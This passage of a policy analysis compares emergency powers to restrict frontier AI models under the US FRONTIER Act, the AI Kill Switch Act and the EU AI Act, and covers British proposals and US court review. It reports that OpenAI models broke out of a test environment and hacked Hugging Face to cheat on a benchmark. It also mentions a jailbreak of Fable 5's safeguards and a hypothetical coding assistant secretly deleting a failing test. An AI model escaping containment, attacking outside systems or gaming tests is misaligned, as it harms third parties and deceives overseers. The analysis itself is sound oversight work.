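A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early. The order lapses seven days after the hearing decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order ends by day 38 unless a final order replaces it. If the developer waits until day 8 or later and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the request does not shorten the order, because 8 + 30 + 7 = 45. However, asking early gives the developer's engineers less time to study the accusation before they have to answer it.

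The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must first decide that request. If the Secretary never does, the restriction ends on day 45. This is a sensible default, although the developer will have lost six weeks of business. During that time, no court can lift the provisional order unless the developer brings a constitutional claim.

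However, a final order requires only that the hearing request has been decided, even if the decision goes against the Secretary. Read literally, the wording would allow the Secretary to find the evidence inadequate at the hearing and still issue a final order a few days later. A court would probably reject that, but the sponsors could rule it out in a few words.

The bill also requires any new provisional order that restricts much the same activity as an earlier one to rest on materially different facts. Without this rule, the Secretary could keep a model offline for years through successive 45-day orders without ever making a finding. A newly discovered jailbreak would probably count as a different fact, so a model with weak safeguards could still face several provisional orders in a row.

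The bill sets no limit on renewals, so final orders can last indefinitely, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The National Emergencies Act is much looser. It lets a president continue a declared emergency for another year with little more than a notice, and successive presidents have continued the one over Iran since 1979. In 2023 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held a hearing on the law, titled *Never-Ending Emergencies*.

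A developer can also apply to have all or part of an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, with written reasons. If the developer already has a fix, this is much quicker than the hearing. An application made on day 3 must get an answer by day 17, while the hearing decision might not come until day 40. The Secretary can summarily reject a repeat application that contains nothing new, so a developer has good reason to finish the repair before first applying.

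### What the order must state

An emergency order has to name the developer and the models, describe the restrictions and give a timeline for compliance. It must also include:

- the conduct or circumstances that create the danger, described with "reasonable particularity";
- the basis for the order, which for a final order means the facts and main reasons;
- the conditions for lifting it;
- any corrective action that would remove the danger.

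The conditions for lifting the order may matter most to the developer, because the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them. With a condition such as "the filter blocks 99% of attempts in a test by CAISI", both sides can tell when the order has to end. But the bill doesn't require measurable conditions. A Secretary could write "when the Secretary is satisfied that the danger has passed", which would leave the developer with little idea of what it has to do.

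The Secretary can always issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. For a final order or a renewal, the Secretary must prepare one if the department has published relevant methods. A model could therefore stay offline for 45 days before the government tests it. Skipping the assessment on the first day is reasonable, but 45 days is more time than testers need. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 during the 18-day June suspension, so the bill could require an assessment by day 20.

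Consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security is a weak check on the Secretary, who appoints that official and can overrule them. The bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out, a complaint made in the title of a LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

### Modified copies and later models

An order against a model also covers any version made by altering its weights, such as by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it with another model. Otherwise a developer could change the model slightly and release it under a new name. But this means that if the developer retrains the model to remove the danger, the retrained version stays under the order until the Secretary lifts it. The Secretary can avoid this by writing an exception into the order, and should do so whenever retraining is the likely fix.

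The order also covers later models that the developer trains "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Developers often use a strong model to write training material for the next one, so an order against one model could delay its successor. These later models can be any size, so the order can cover even a small one below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

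An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. It would not bind a rival that independently copied the restricted model's answers. If the model's weights are open, a download site that kept offering the files might count as acting together with the developer, but a stranger who had already downloaded them probably would not.

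Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or gets someone else to break it, faces up to ten years in prison.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their skill on a test called ExploitGym, and the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on that test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI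 model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to support a joint investigation.

Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the same day other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Lieu cited the hack as a reason for his bill. But the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the hack better explains why the bill received attention than what it contains.

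### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the federal cyber-defence agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule every year.

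| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must come first | An imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Warning to the developer | Required unless the danger is too imminent | Not required |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
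| Objection within the government | 10 days to ask for a hearing, then 30 to decide | 48 hours to petition, then 5 days to decide |
| If the Secretary doesn't decide | A final order is impossible | The petition fails |
| Largest daily fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. After a listed incident, the Secretary could order these or other steps, as long as they were "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This limit is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't expressly require orders to be proportionate.

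The requirement that an order be proportionate would matter a lot, because some of the listed incidents involve no harm, such as a model concealing an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. A coding assistant that secretly deleted a failing test to make its work look finished would arguably have done both. The Secretary could then issue an order against it, and only the proportionality requirement would prevent a shutdown.

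The U.S. House of Representatives text handles the aftermath of an order better than the FRONTIER Act does. It requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators will need. The company must also tell its users how the order may affect them, which would have helped Anthropic's customers on the evening of 12 June. The Secretary must then check that the company has complied. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require any of these steps.

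The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. A company that fixed its model in a week would have to rely on the Secretary's goodwill or file a lawsuit within 60 days. If it petitions the Secretary to reconsider and gets no answer within five days, the petition counts as refused.

Aviation law uses the same short deadlines but is fairer because a separate agency reviews the claim of an emergency. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the pilot has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is one. The National Transportation Safety Board then rules within five days and can put the suspension on hold. Either AI bill could similarly name an outside panel to decide within five days whether the danger is urgent enough to restrict the model before a full hearing.

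#### Whether the bills would reach their own examples

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face hack and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but the bill's text does not fit either well.

The bill allows emergency orders only after an incident has occurred. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has reported that the model resisted a shutdown, hid its actions, pursued its own goals or caused a disaster, so Homeland Security could not have issued an order. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, described it more broadly, as letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

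The Hugging Face hack was the kind of incident the bill covers, but it began in a structured test, so the bill's exclusion for testing may apply. The model was also unreleased and earned nothing, while the bill covers companies that sell a covered technology and earn enough money from it. OpenAI earns a lot from its other models, so a court might treat the company as covered for all of them, but the bill's text is unclear on this.

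The FRONTIER Act clearly applies to internal use, so it would cover both of OpenAI's models. The hack also resembles two kinds of conduct in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. The Secretary would still have to show a risk of harm on the bill's catastrophic scale, and would have to argue that models able to break into Hugging Face could next break into something like a hospital network. A narrow order would fit that danger well, such as one forbidding hacking tests on either model in any environment with a route to the internet.

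Such an order would come only after an escape, which may be why Subramanyam wanted the containment rules that Kelley reported. Requiring dangerous tests to be properly isolated would do more good than a power to stop the next one.

Both powers would affect people outside the United States, because shutting down an American developer's model also cuts off its foreign customers. Other governments were already uneasy about this. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch".

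### The June suspension under section 8

Suppose that the FRONTIER Act had been law in June 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used section 8 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead of an export-control letter. The dates would have been:

- *12 June, before the order*: Lutnick warns Anthropic, explains the fault and lets the company respond and fix it, or records in writing why there is no time.
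- *12 June, 5:21 p.m.*: Anthropic receives the provisional order.
- *15 June*: Congress must have a copy by now.
- *22 June*: Anthropic's last day to ask for a hearing.
- *22 July*: Lutnick's last day to decide, if Anthropic waited until 22 June to ask.
- *27 July*: the provisional order lapses, unless Lutnick has replaced it with a final one.
- *25 October*: a final order issued on 27 July lapses, unless Lutnick renews it.

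The 1 p.m. phone call on 12 June might have counted as a warning, but it would have been a poor one, because the company couldn't fix a fault that nobody had described to it.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. An order under section 8 would have required Lutnick to describe the jailbreak, give the preliminary basis for the order, and state what would end it. If a better classifier would have been enough, the order would have had to say so. The two sides spent days disagreeing over what the government wanted, and a one-page order might have prevented much of that.

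Lutnick would also have needed a separate explanation for Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. And to lock out Anthropic's foreign employees, he would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that their work on the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information Lutnick had relied on, presumably including Amazon's findings and the NSA's review of them. But section 8 sets no deadline for giving the developer this information before the hearing, so Anthropic might have waited weeks for it. The bill also makes no exception for classified material at the hearing, so Lutnick might have had to choose between showing secret intelligence to Anthropic's lawyers and leaving it out of the case.

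Section 8 might not have brought the models back sooner. The actual suspension ended on 30 June, more than three weeks before the last possible date for a hearing decision. If Anthropic had applied on Tuesday 16 June to have the order lifted, Lutnick's answer would also have been due on 30 June. A Secretary could have kept the models offline until 27 July on a preliminary determination alone.

The terms of the release would probably have been different, however. Lutnick lifted the export controls after Anthropic promised, among other things, to work with the government on protocols for future models. Section 8 requires the Secretary to lift an order once the danger is no longer imminent, whether or not the company has agreed to anything else. Anthropic could still have made those promises, but Lutnick could not lawfully have kept the controls in place to get them.

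#### Whether Lutnick could have used the letter anyway

All of this assumes that Lutnick would have had to use section 8. The bill would make any other federal restriction based on an imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable, but an official could avoid that rule by giving a different reason for the restriction.

Lutnick's later statements offer one. Axios reported that the letter of 26 June, which let some customers back onto Mythos 5, discussed the models' "diversion risks". The announcement of 30 June did too, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is an export-control term for goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. A Secretary could say that a letter restricting a model was about who might get it, not about catastrophe, and so had nothing to do with section 8.

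Anthropic would have had a good reply, because the bill covers restrictions that rest "in whole or in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk, and diversion of a hacking model is alarming mainly because of the attacks that might follow. But the company would have had to win that argument in court while its models stayed offline. The sponsors could close the gap by applying section 8 to any federal order that restricts a named frontier model because of what it can do, however the official describes the danger.

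### How an older emergency power worked

American drug law has contained a similar power since 1962. If the health secretary finds that a medicine on sale is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend its approval immediately and must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. The secretary has to make this decision personally.

The government has used the power against a human medicine only once, to suspend the diabetes pill phenformin. The drug sometimes caused a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. A campaign group petitioned for a suspension in April 1977, and Secretary Joseph Califano ordered one on 25 July. He gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments, and a small number of patients could keep taking the drug under special permission. The ordinary withdrawal procedure did not finish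 until late 1978.

The health department's drug rule defines an emergency better than the FRONTIER Act does. Under the rule, a hazard is imminent if officials should correct it immediately rather than let it continue while they hold a hearing, even if the injury itself is some way off. This definition ties the emergency power to its purpose, which is to cover the time an ordinary procedure would take. Congress could replace the FRONTIER Act's vague "present or impending" with the drug rule's wording, with few changes.

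Califano's 90 days also show that an urgent order need not take effect overnight. Stopping a diabetes drug suddenly can hurt the people who take it, and suddenly withdrawing a model can hurt a hospital that uses it to find flaws in its network. Because a section 8 order must include a timeline for compliance, the Secretary could cut off anonymous users at once and give hospitals two weeks to switch. A danger that could cause a disaster within days would leave no time for such a delay, but most of the dangers discussed so far are slower.

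The comparison is weaker on evidence, because Califano could count patients who had died, while a Commerce Secretary will usually be trying to prevent a harm that has never happened. This is a good reason for AI orders to expire quickly, even though the drug suspension did not have to.

The government has used the drug power only once, but the power is still useful. Manufacturers usually withdraw a dangerous medicine themselves when the regulator presses them, partly because they know it could use this power. AI developers would probably do the same, so most disputes under section 8 would end with an informal request and a voluntary withdrawal. The developer would then get no written basis, conditions for release, hearing or expiry date, because these all depend on an order. Congress could fix this by letting any developer that withdraws a model at the government's request demand the written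 statement an order would have contained.

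## Powers in the European Union and proposals in the United Kingdom

The American emergency powers exist only in bills. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 already allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand that a developer take a dangerous model off the market in all 27 member states. The United Kingdom has no such law, and in November 2026 a parliamentary committee listed the resulting gaps.

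### When the EU powers began

The AI Act put duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment moved the deadlines for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

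The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review, it also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sole charge of certain products built on them. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less power over those models until then.

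No public report shows that the Commission had used these powers to restrict or withdraw a model, or to fine a developer, by early December 2026. It may have asked developers for information without the public knowing, because such requests can stay confidential.

### Which models the EU covers

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation.

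The European Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a smaller model because of its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. If someone produced a dangerous model with 10^24 operations by copying a larger one, the Commission could bring it under the rules without new legislation, which officials could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

CSIS notes that the American bills concentrate on mass casualties and very large damage, while the EU also counts large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm. A threshold of 50 deaths is crude, but developers can understand it, whereas "systemic risk" leaves much more to the Commission's judgement.

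The definition usefully limits systemic risks to those specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore borrow Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 and argue to EU regulators that a risk is not systemic because weaker models could do the same.

The Act mostly governs models that a company puts on the EU market. It largely does not cover models that stay inside an American laboratory, including the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face.

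### From an alert to an evaluation

Article 68 of the Act creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground allows the panel to flag a small model that the computing threshold missed.

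An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, under the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel can have up to 60 members, so a full one would need 31 votes. This procedure suits a considered warning about a new ability better than an urgent one about a newly found jailbreak. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers once it has informed the board of member states' representatives, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can also act without an alert, but it doesn't have to act on one, which is the same weakness as in the FRONTIER Act's referrals.

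The Commission can also demand documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and to everything that the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This power is valuable because a company that could read the testers' questions might quietly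 fix only the faults they were testing for.

The Commission chooses the experts, so a developer can't pick a lenient one. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

The Commission may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly to carry out an evaluation. The regulation doesn't prohibit choosing a member who voted for the alert that led to it. That person would know the problem well but would have a reputation to protect if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. A rule excluding members who voted for the alert would be a small burden, because the panel is large enough to supply other evaluators.

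### From an evaluation to a restriction

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text as it stands after the Omnibus. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

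"Request" is a misleadingly gentle word, because a developer that refuses can face a fine.

Article 93 requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can demand a better filter, but lets it demand withdrawal whenever it considers that necessary and appropriate. The legislators can hardly have meant the harsher measure to need less evidence. The EU treaties also require EU institutions to act proportionately, so a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a filter wasn't enough. It would still be better for Article 93 to require an evaluation for both measures.

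Before it requests a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and can reopen the case if the developer breaks it. The promise must address a systemic risk, which was not required of the promises that ended the June suspension.

Article 94 gives developers procedural rights taken from the EU's product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it takes the measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure.

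### The urgent route

The Commission's July regulation also lets it act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens a formal case. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act, which means that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, before a full investigation.

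This power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order because it requires a breach, while danger alone is enough for the order. If a developer complied with the law and its model still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that the danger itself shows a failure to reduce systemic risk, or use the slower route.

In other respects the interim power is looser than the American bill. The regulation sets no expiry date for an interim measure and doesn't require an evaluation of the model before or after the measure is imposed.

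The power's legal basis may also be weak. The regulation relies on two articles of the Act that let the Commission write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that a ban on selling a product goes beyond detailed arrangements. The EU wrote interim measures against online platforms and the largest digital companies into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act themselves. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it demand a model's withdrawal, so the regulation only adds a quicker way to do so. The question will remain open until a court hears a case.

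Suppose that Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in September 2026 and reported this to the European Commission. Under the ordinary procedure, the Commission would test the model and then normally give Anthropic two weeks to respond, so a restriction before October would be unlikely. Under the urgent procedure, it could act within days, but it would have to name a duty that Anthropic had apparently broken. Either way, the order would apply to the EU market, so Anthropic's foreign researchers in California could keep working on the repair, which Lutnick's letter prevented them from doing.

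### Fines, evidence and the courts

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The FRONTIER Act's fines, at $10 million a day, would pass that limit after about two months. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate, so a company that kept earning €100 million a month from a model it had been told to withdraw could recover the €600 million in six months. Its business customers might be less willing to risk using the model. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to fine the developer for the underlying breach, or treat the interim measure as a request under Article 93.

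Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer then gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read nearly all the other documents without redactions if they promise not to share the contents. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable arrangement for secret evidence at its hearings and could usefully copy this one.

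But the developer has no right to see the file until the Commission issues its preliminary findings. It therefore sees the evidence before it pays any fine. If an interim measure takes its model off the market, however, the findings may still be months away, and until then the developer has only the Commission's stated grounds.

A developer can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a restriction, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but for a restriction they can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully. They usually allow the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. The Court of Justice set out this requirement in 2005, when it upheld the annulment of a Commission decision that had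 blocked a merger between the packaging companies Tetra Laval and Sidel. An AI developer could use this rule to challenge a restriction based on a single test that had not been repeated.

These courts are thorough but very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the Court of Justice settled the main dispute in Intel's favour only in 2024. A measure stays in force during the case unless the company asks for a suspension and the judges grant it. The company must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the judges rarely accept lost income as irreparable. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so for most developers the decision on suspension would matter more than the final judgment.

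| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with no known use | A bill |
| Ground for an urgent restriction | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who picks the outside tester | The Commission | The developer, from licensed firms |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the law | Covered |
| Expiry of an urgent restriction | None stated | 45 days |
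| Deadline for the official decision | None stated | 30 days after a hearing request |

The EU does well on technical competence if the Commission evaluates a model before restricting it. Its process is far more transparent than the June letter, because the law is public and the Commission must give the developer reasons. The public may learn less than the developer, since alerts are sent through a secure channel and published decisions omit business secrets. Proportionality is the hardest of the three to judge. The measures range from better documentation to recall, and courts can strike down an excessive one, but "systemic risk" is a broad concept and nobody has yet seen how the Commission will apply it.

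### Industry objections

Companies have complained mostly about uncertainty. Industry and some member states objected that the technical standards for proving compliance weren't ready, and the Commission responded with the Omnibus, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That delay helped makers of high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It is fair to reply that a developer can skip the code and show compliance in another way, but a developer that does so gives up an advantage, because the Commission takes promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

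CSIS found that companies tend to prefer flexible frameworks that leave decisions to them. Compulsory outside evaluation has been controversial in Europe as well as in the American states, and the Act doesn't require every developer to hire an outside evaluator. The Commission can send its own experts, which partly makes up for this, but only for the models it chooses to examine.

Sharing a model's weights with experts also increases the risk of theft, because each expert who receives them is one more target for a foreign intelligence service. The regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them, but sets no minimum standard. The Commission has little reason to take a copy of the weights when a test can run on the developer's own machines.

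### The gaps a British committee found

Britain has plenty of technical skill in its AI Security Institute but almost no legal power. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee, whose members come from three parties, identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. Four of them bear directly on restrictions.

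The first gap is access to models. Developers can refuse the institute an early look at a model, or stop cooperating after an unwelcome result. In the committee's view, the institute lacks a statutory power that would stop access from depending on developers' goodwill. The EU regulation shows how precise such a power can be about weights, logging and deadlines.

The committee is concerned that nobody is required to verify a developer's safety claims independently. It also sees a commercial opportunity for Britain in exporting AI testing services. That is a reasonable hope, but a country that sells assurance to developers will need to guard against the kind of leniency that made the credit ratings of mortgage securities unreliable.

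The third gap is safety evidence before release. The EU is less useful as an example here, because its rules require developers to assess their models but not to get the Commission's approval before releasing them.

The fourth is the power to restrict or halt a release. The committee points out that under voluntary cooperation, nothing guarantees any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also says that a government accountable to Parliament, informed by researchers, must settle such disagreements by deciding what risk is acceptable. This makes it urgent to close another of the ten gaps, Britain's lack of a definition of the harms and risks it will accept. Without one, neither a developer nor a judge could tell whether a minister's order went too far.

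More broadly, the committee thinks Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models;
- an international convention.

It calls on the government to publish a strategy explaining how these would fit with existing law. A strategy would help, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found in September that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the others.

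It responds to the objection that rules would hold back growth by arguing that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. The argument is plausible for hospitals and banks but weaker for the many people who use chatbots every day without such assurance.

### The British government's answer

The government usually has two months to reply to a committee, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. It had published no formal reply by early December. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said only, in a September letter to committee chair Liam Byrne, that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration (Narayan, 2026). By October ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

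The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI used for good. He suggested that the independent experts doing the verification might work inside the laboratories. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

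These principles cover much of what the committee asked for on verification and some of what it asked for on access. They are vaguer about stopping a model. Burnham said that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and intervene", but did not say which official could order a company to stop, or on what evidence. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so legislation may not come soon.

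Byrne also complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may have been justified, but a British law could let the evaluator say publicly whether it agreed with them, as Anthropic's framework recommends.

Ministers also have to decide who would hold a power to stop a model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should be independent and technical, and should not become a regulator. Developers may well share less with a body that can punish them, and the committee itself attributes much of the institute's work to voluntary cooperation. Parliament could leave testing to the institute and give the power to a minister or a separate regulator, who would have to publish the institute's findings alongside any order.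 In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office both investigates developers and prepares the decisions against them.

The power will have limited reach no matter who holds it, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. A British order could stop a company from serving customers in Britain, but a criminal abroad could still use the same model to attack a British hospital. A better filter would protect Britain more than a national ban, as long as the developer installed it everywhere. The committee is now collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

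## What courts can review

A developer that thinks a restriction is unlawful can ask a court to lift it. How much the court can review depends largely on which law officials used to impose the restriction, and under export law it can review very little.

### What a developer can contest today

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge cancel a decision that exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or rests on poor reasoning. Most export decisions can't be challenged this way, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the act's judicial review provisions. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described much the same exemption in the export law of that time.

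Anthropic therefore couldn't have used the 1946 act to ask a judge whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was serious enough, or whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had ignored the evidence about other models.

It could have argued that Commerce had gone entirely beyond the export statute, the same argument made by the customer who sued on 23 June. Courts hear such claims but rarely uphold them. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected one brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. In 2025 the Supreme Court described the test as requiring that an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A developer could have the better reading of export law and still fail that test. Commerce's old opinions that remote use of software is not an export would help,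 but they would not be enough alone because they are not statutory prohibitions.

A company could also disobey the order and fight the penalty. Commerce must hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil fine for an export violation, so a company that breaks an order gets a fuller hearing than one that obeys it. This is not a sensible option, because a wilful violation can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

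Constitutional claims are more promising. Judges assume that Congress did not mean to bar them unless a statute says so very clearly. A developer's most useful constitutional claims are that officials denied it a fair procedure and that they punished or restricted its speech.

### Notice and unclassified evidence

The leading case on fair procedure in national-security decisions is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them, on the advice of the committee that reviews foreign investment (CFIUS). The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review whether the procedure was fair, and that it was not. The government had to tell the company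 what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the ruling did not return its wind farms. The parties settled the case in 2015.

In August 2026 the same court applied a similar rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Officials have to provide notice, the unclassified material and a chance to answer in writing before they act, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

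The June letter looks weak by this standard if Anthropic is right that officials gave it only verbal evidence. The government would reply that the danger was urgent and that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners, a principle courts have accepted for more than a century. Anthropic could answer that the order also took the models away from Americans, as Lutnick reportedly intended. Even if Anthropic won, it would most likely get only the evidence and a chance to respond, and Commerce could then issue the same order again with better documentation.

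### The supply-chain cases

Anthropic has already made these constitutional claims in court, in a dispute over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under those laws go to different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

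In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that officials had:

- retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment;
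- denied it notice and a chance to respond, in breach of the Fifth Amendment;
- misapplied the supply-chain law and acted arbitrarily.

The government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of them. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained in sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if anyone had asked. This is a strong practical reason to hear from a developer before restricting it, because the developer may know that the feared event is technically impossible.

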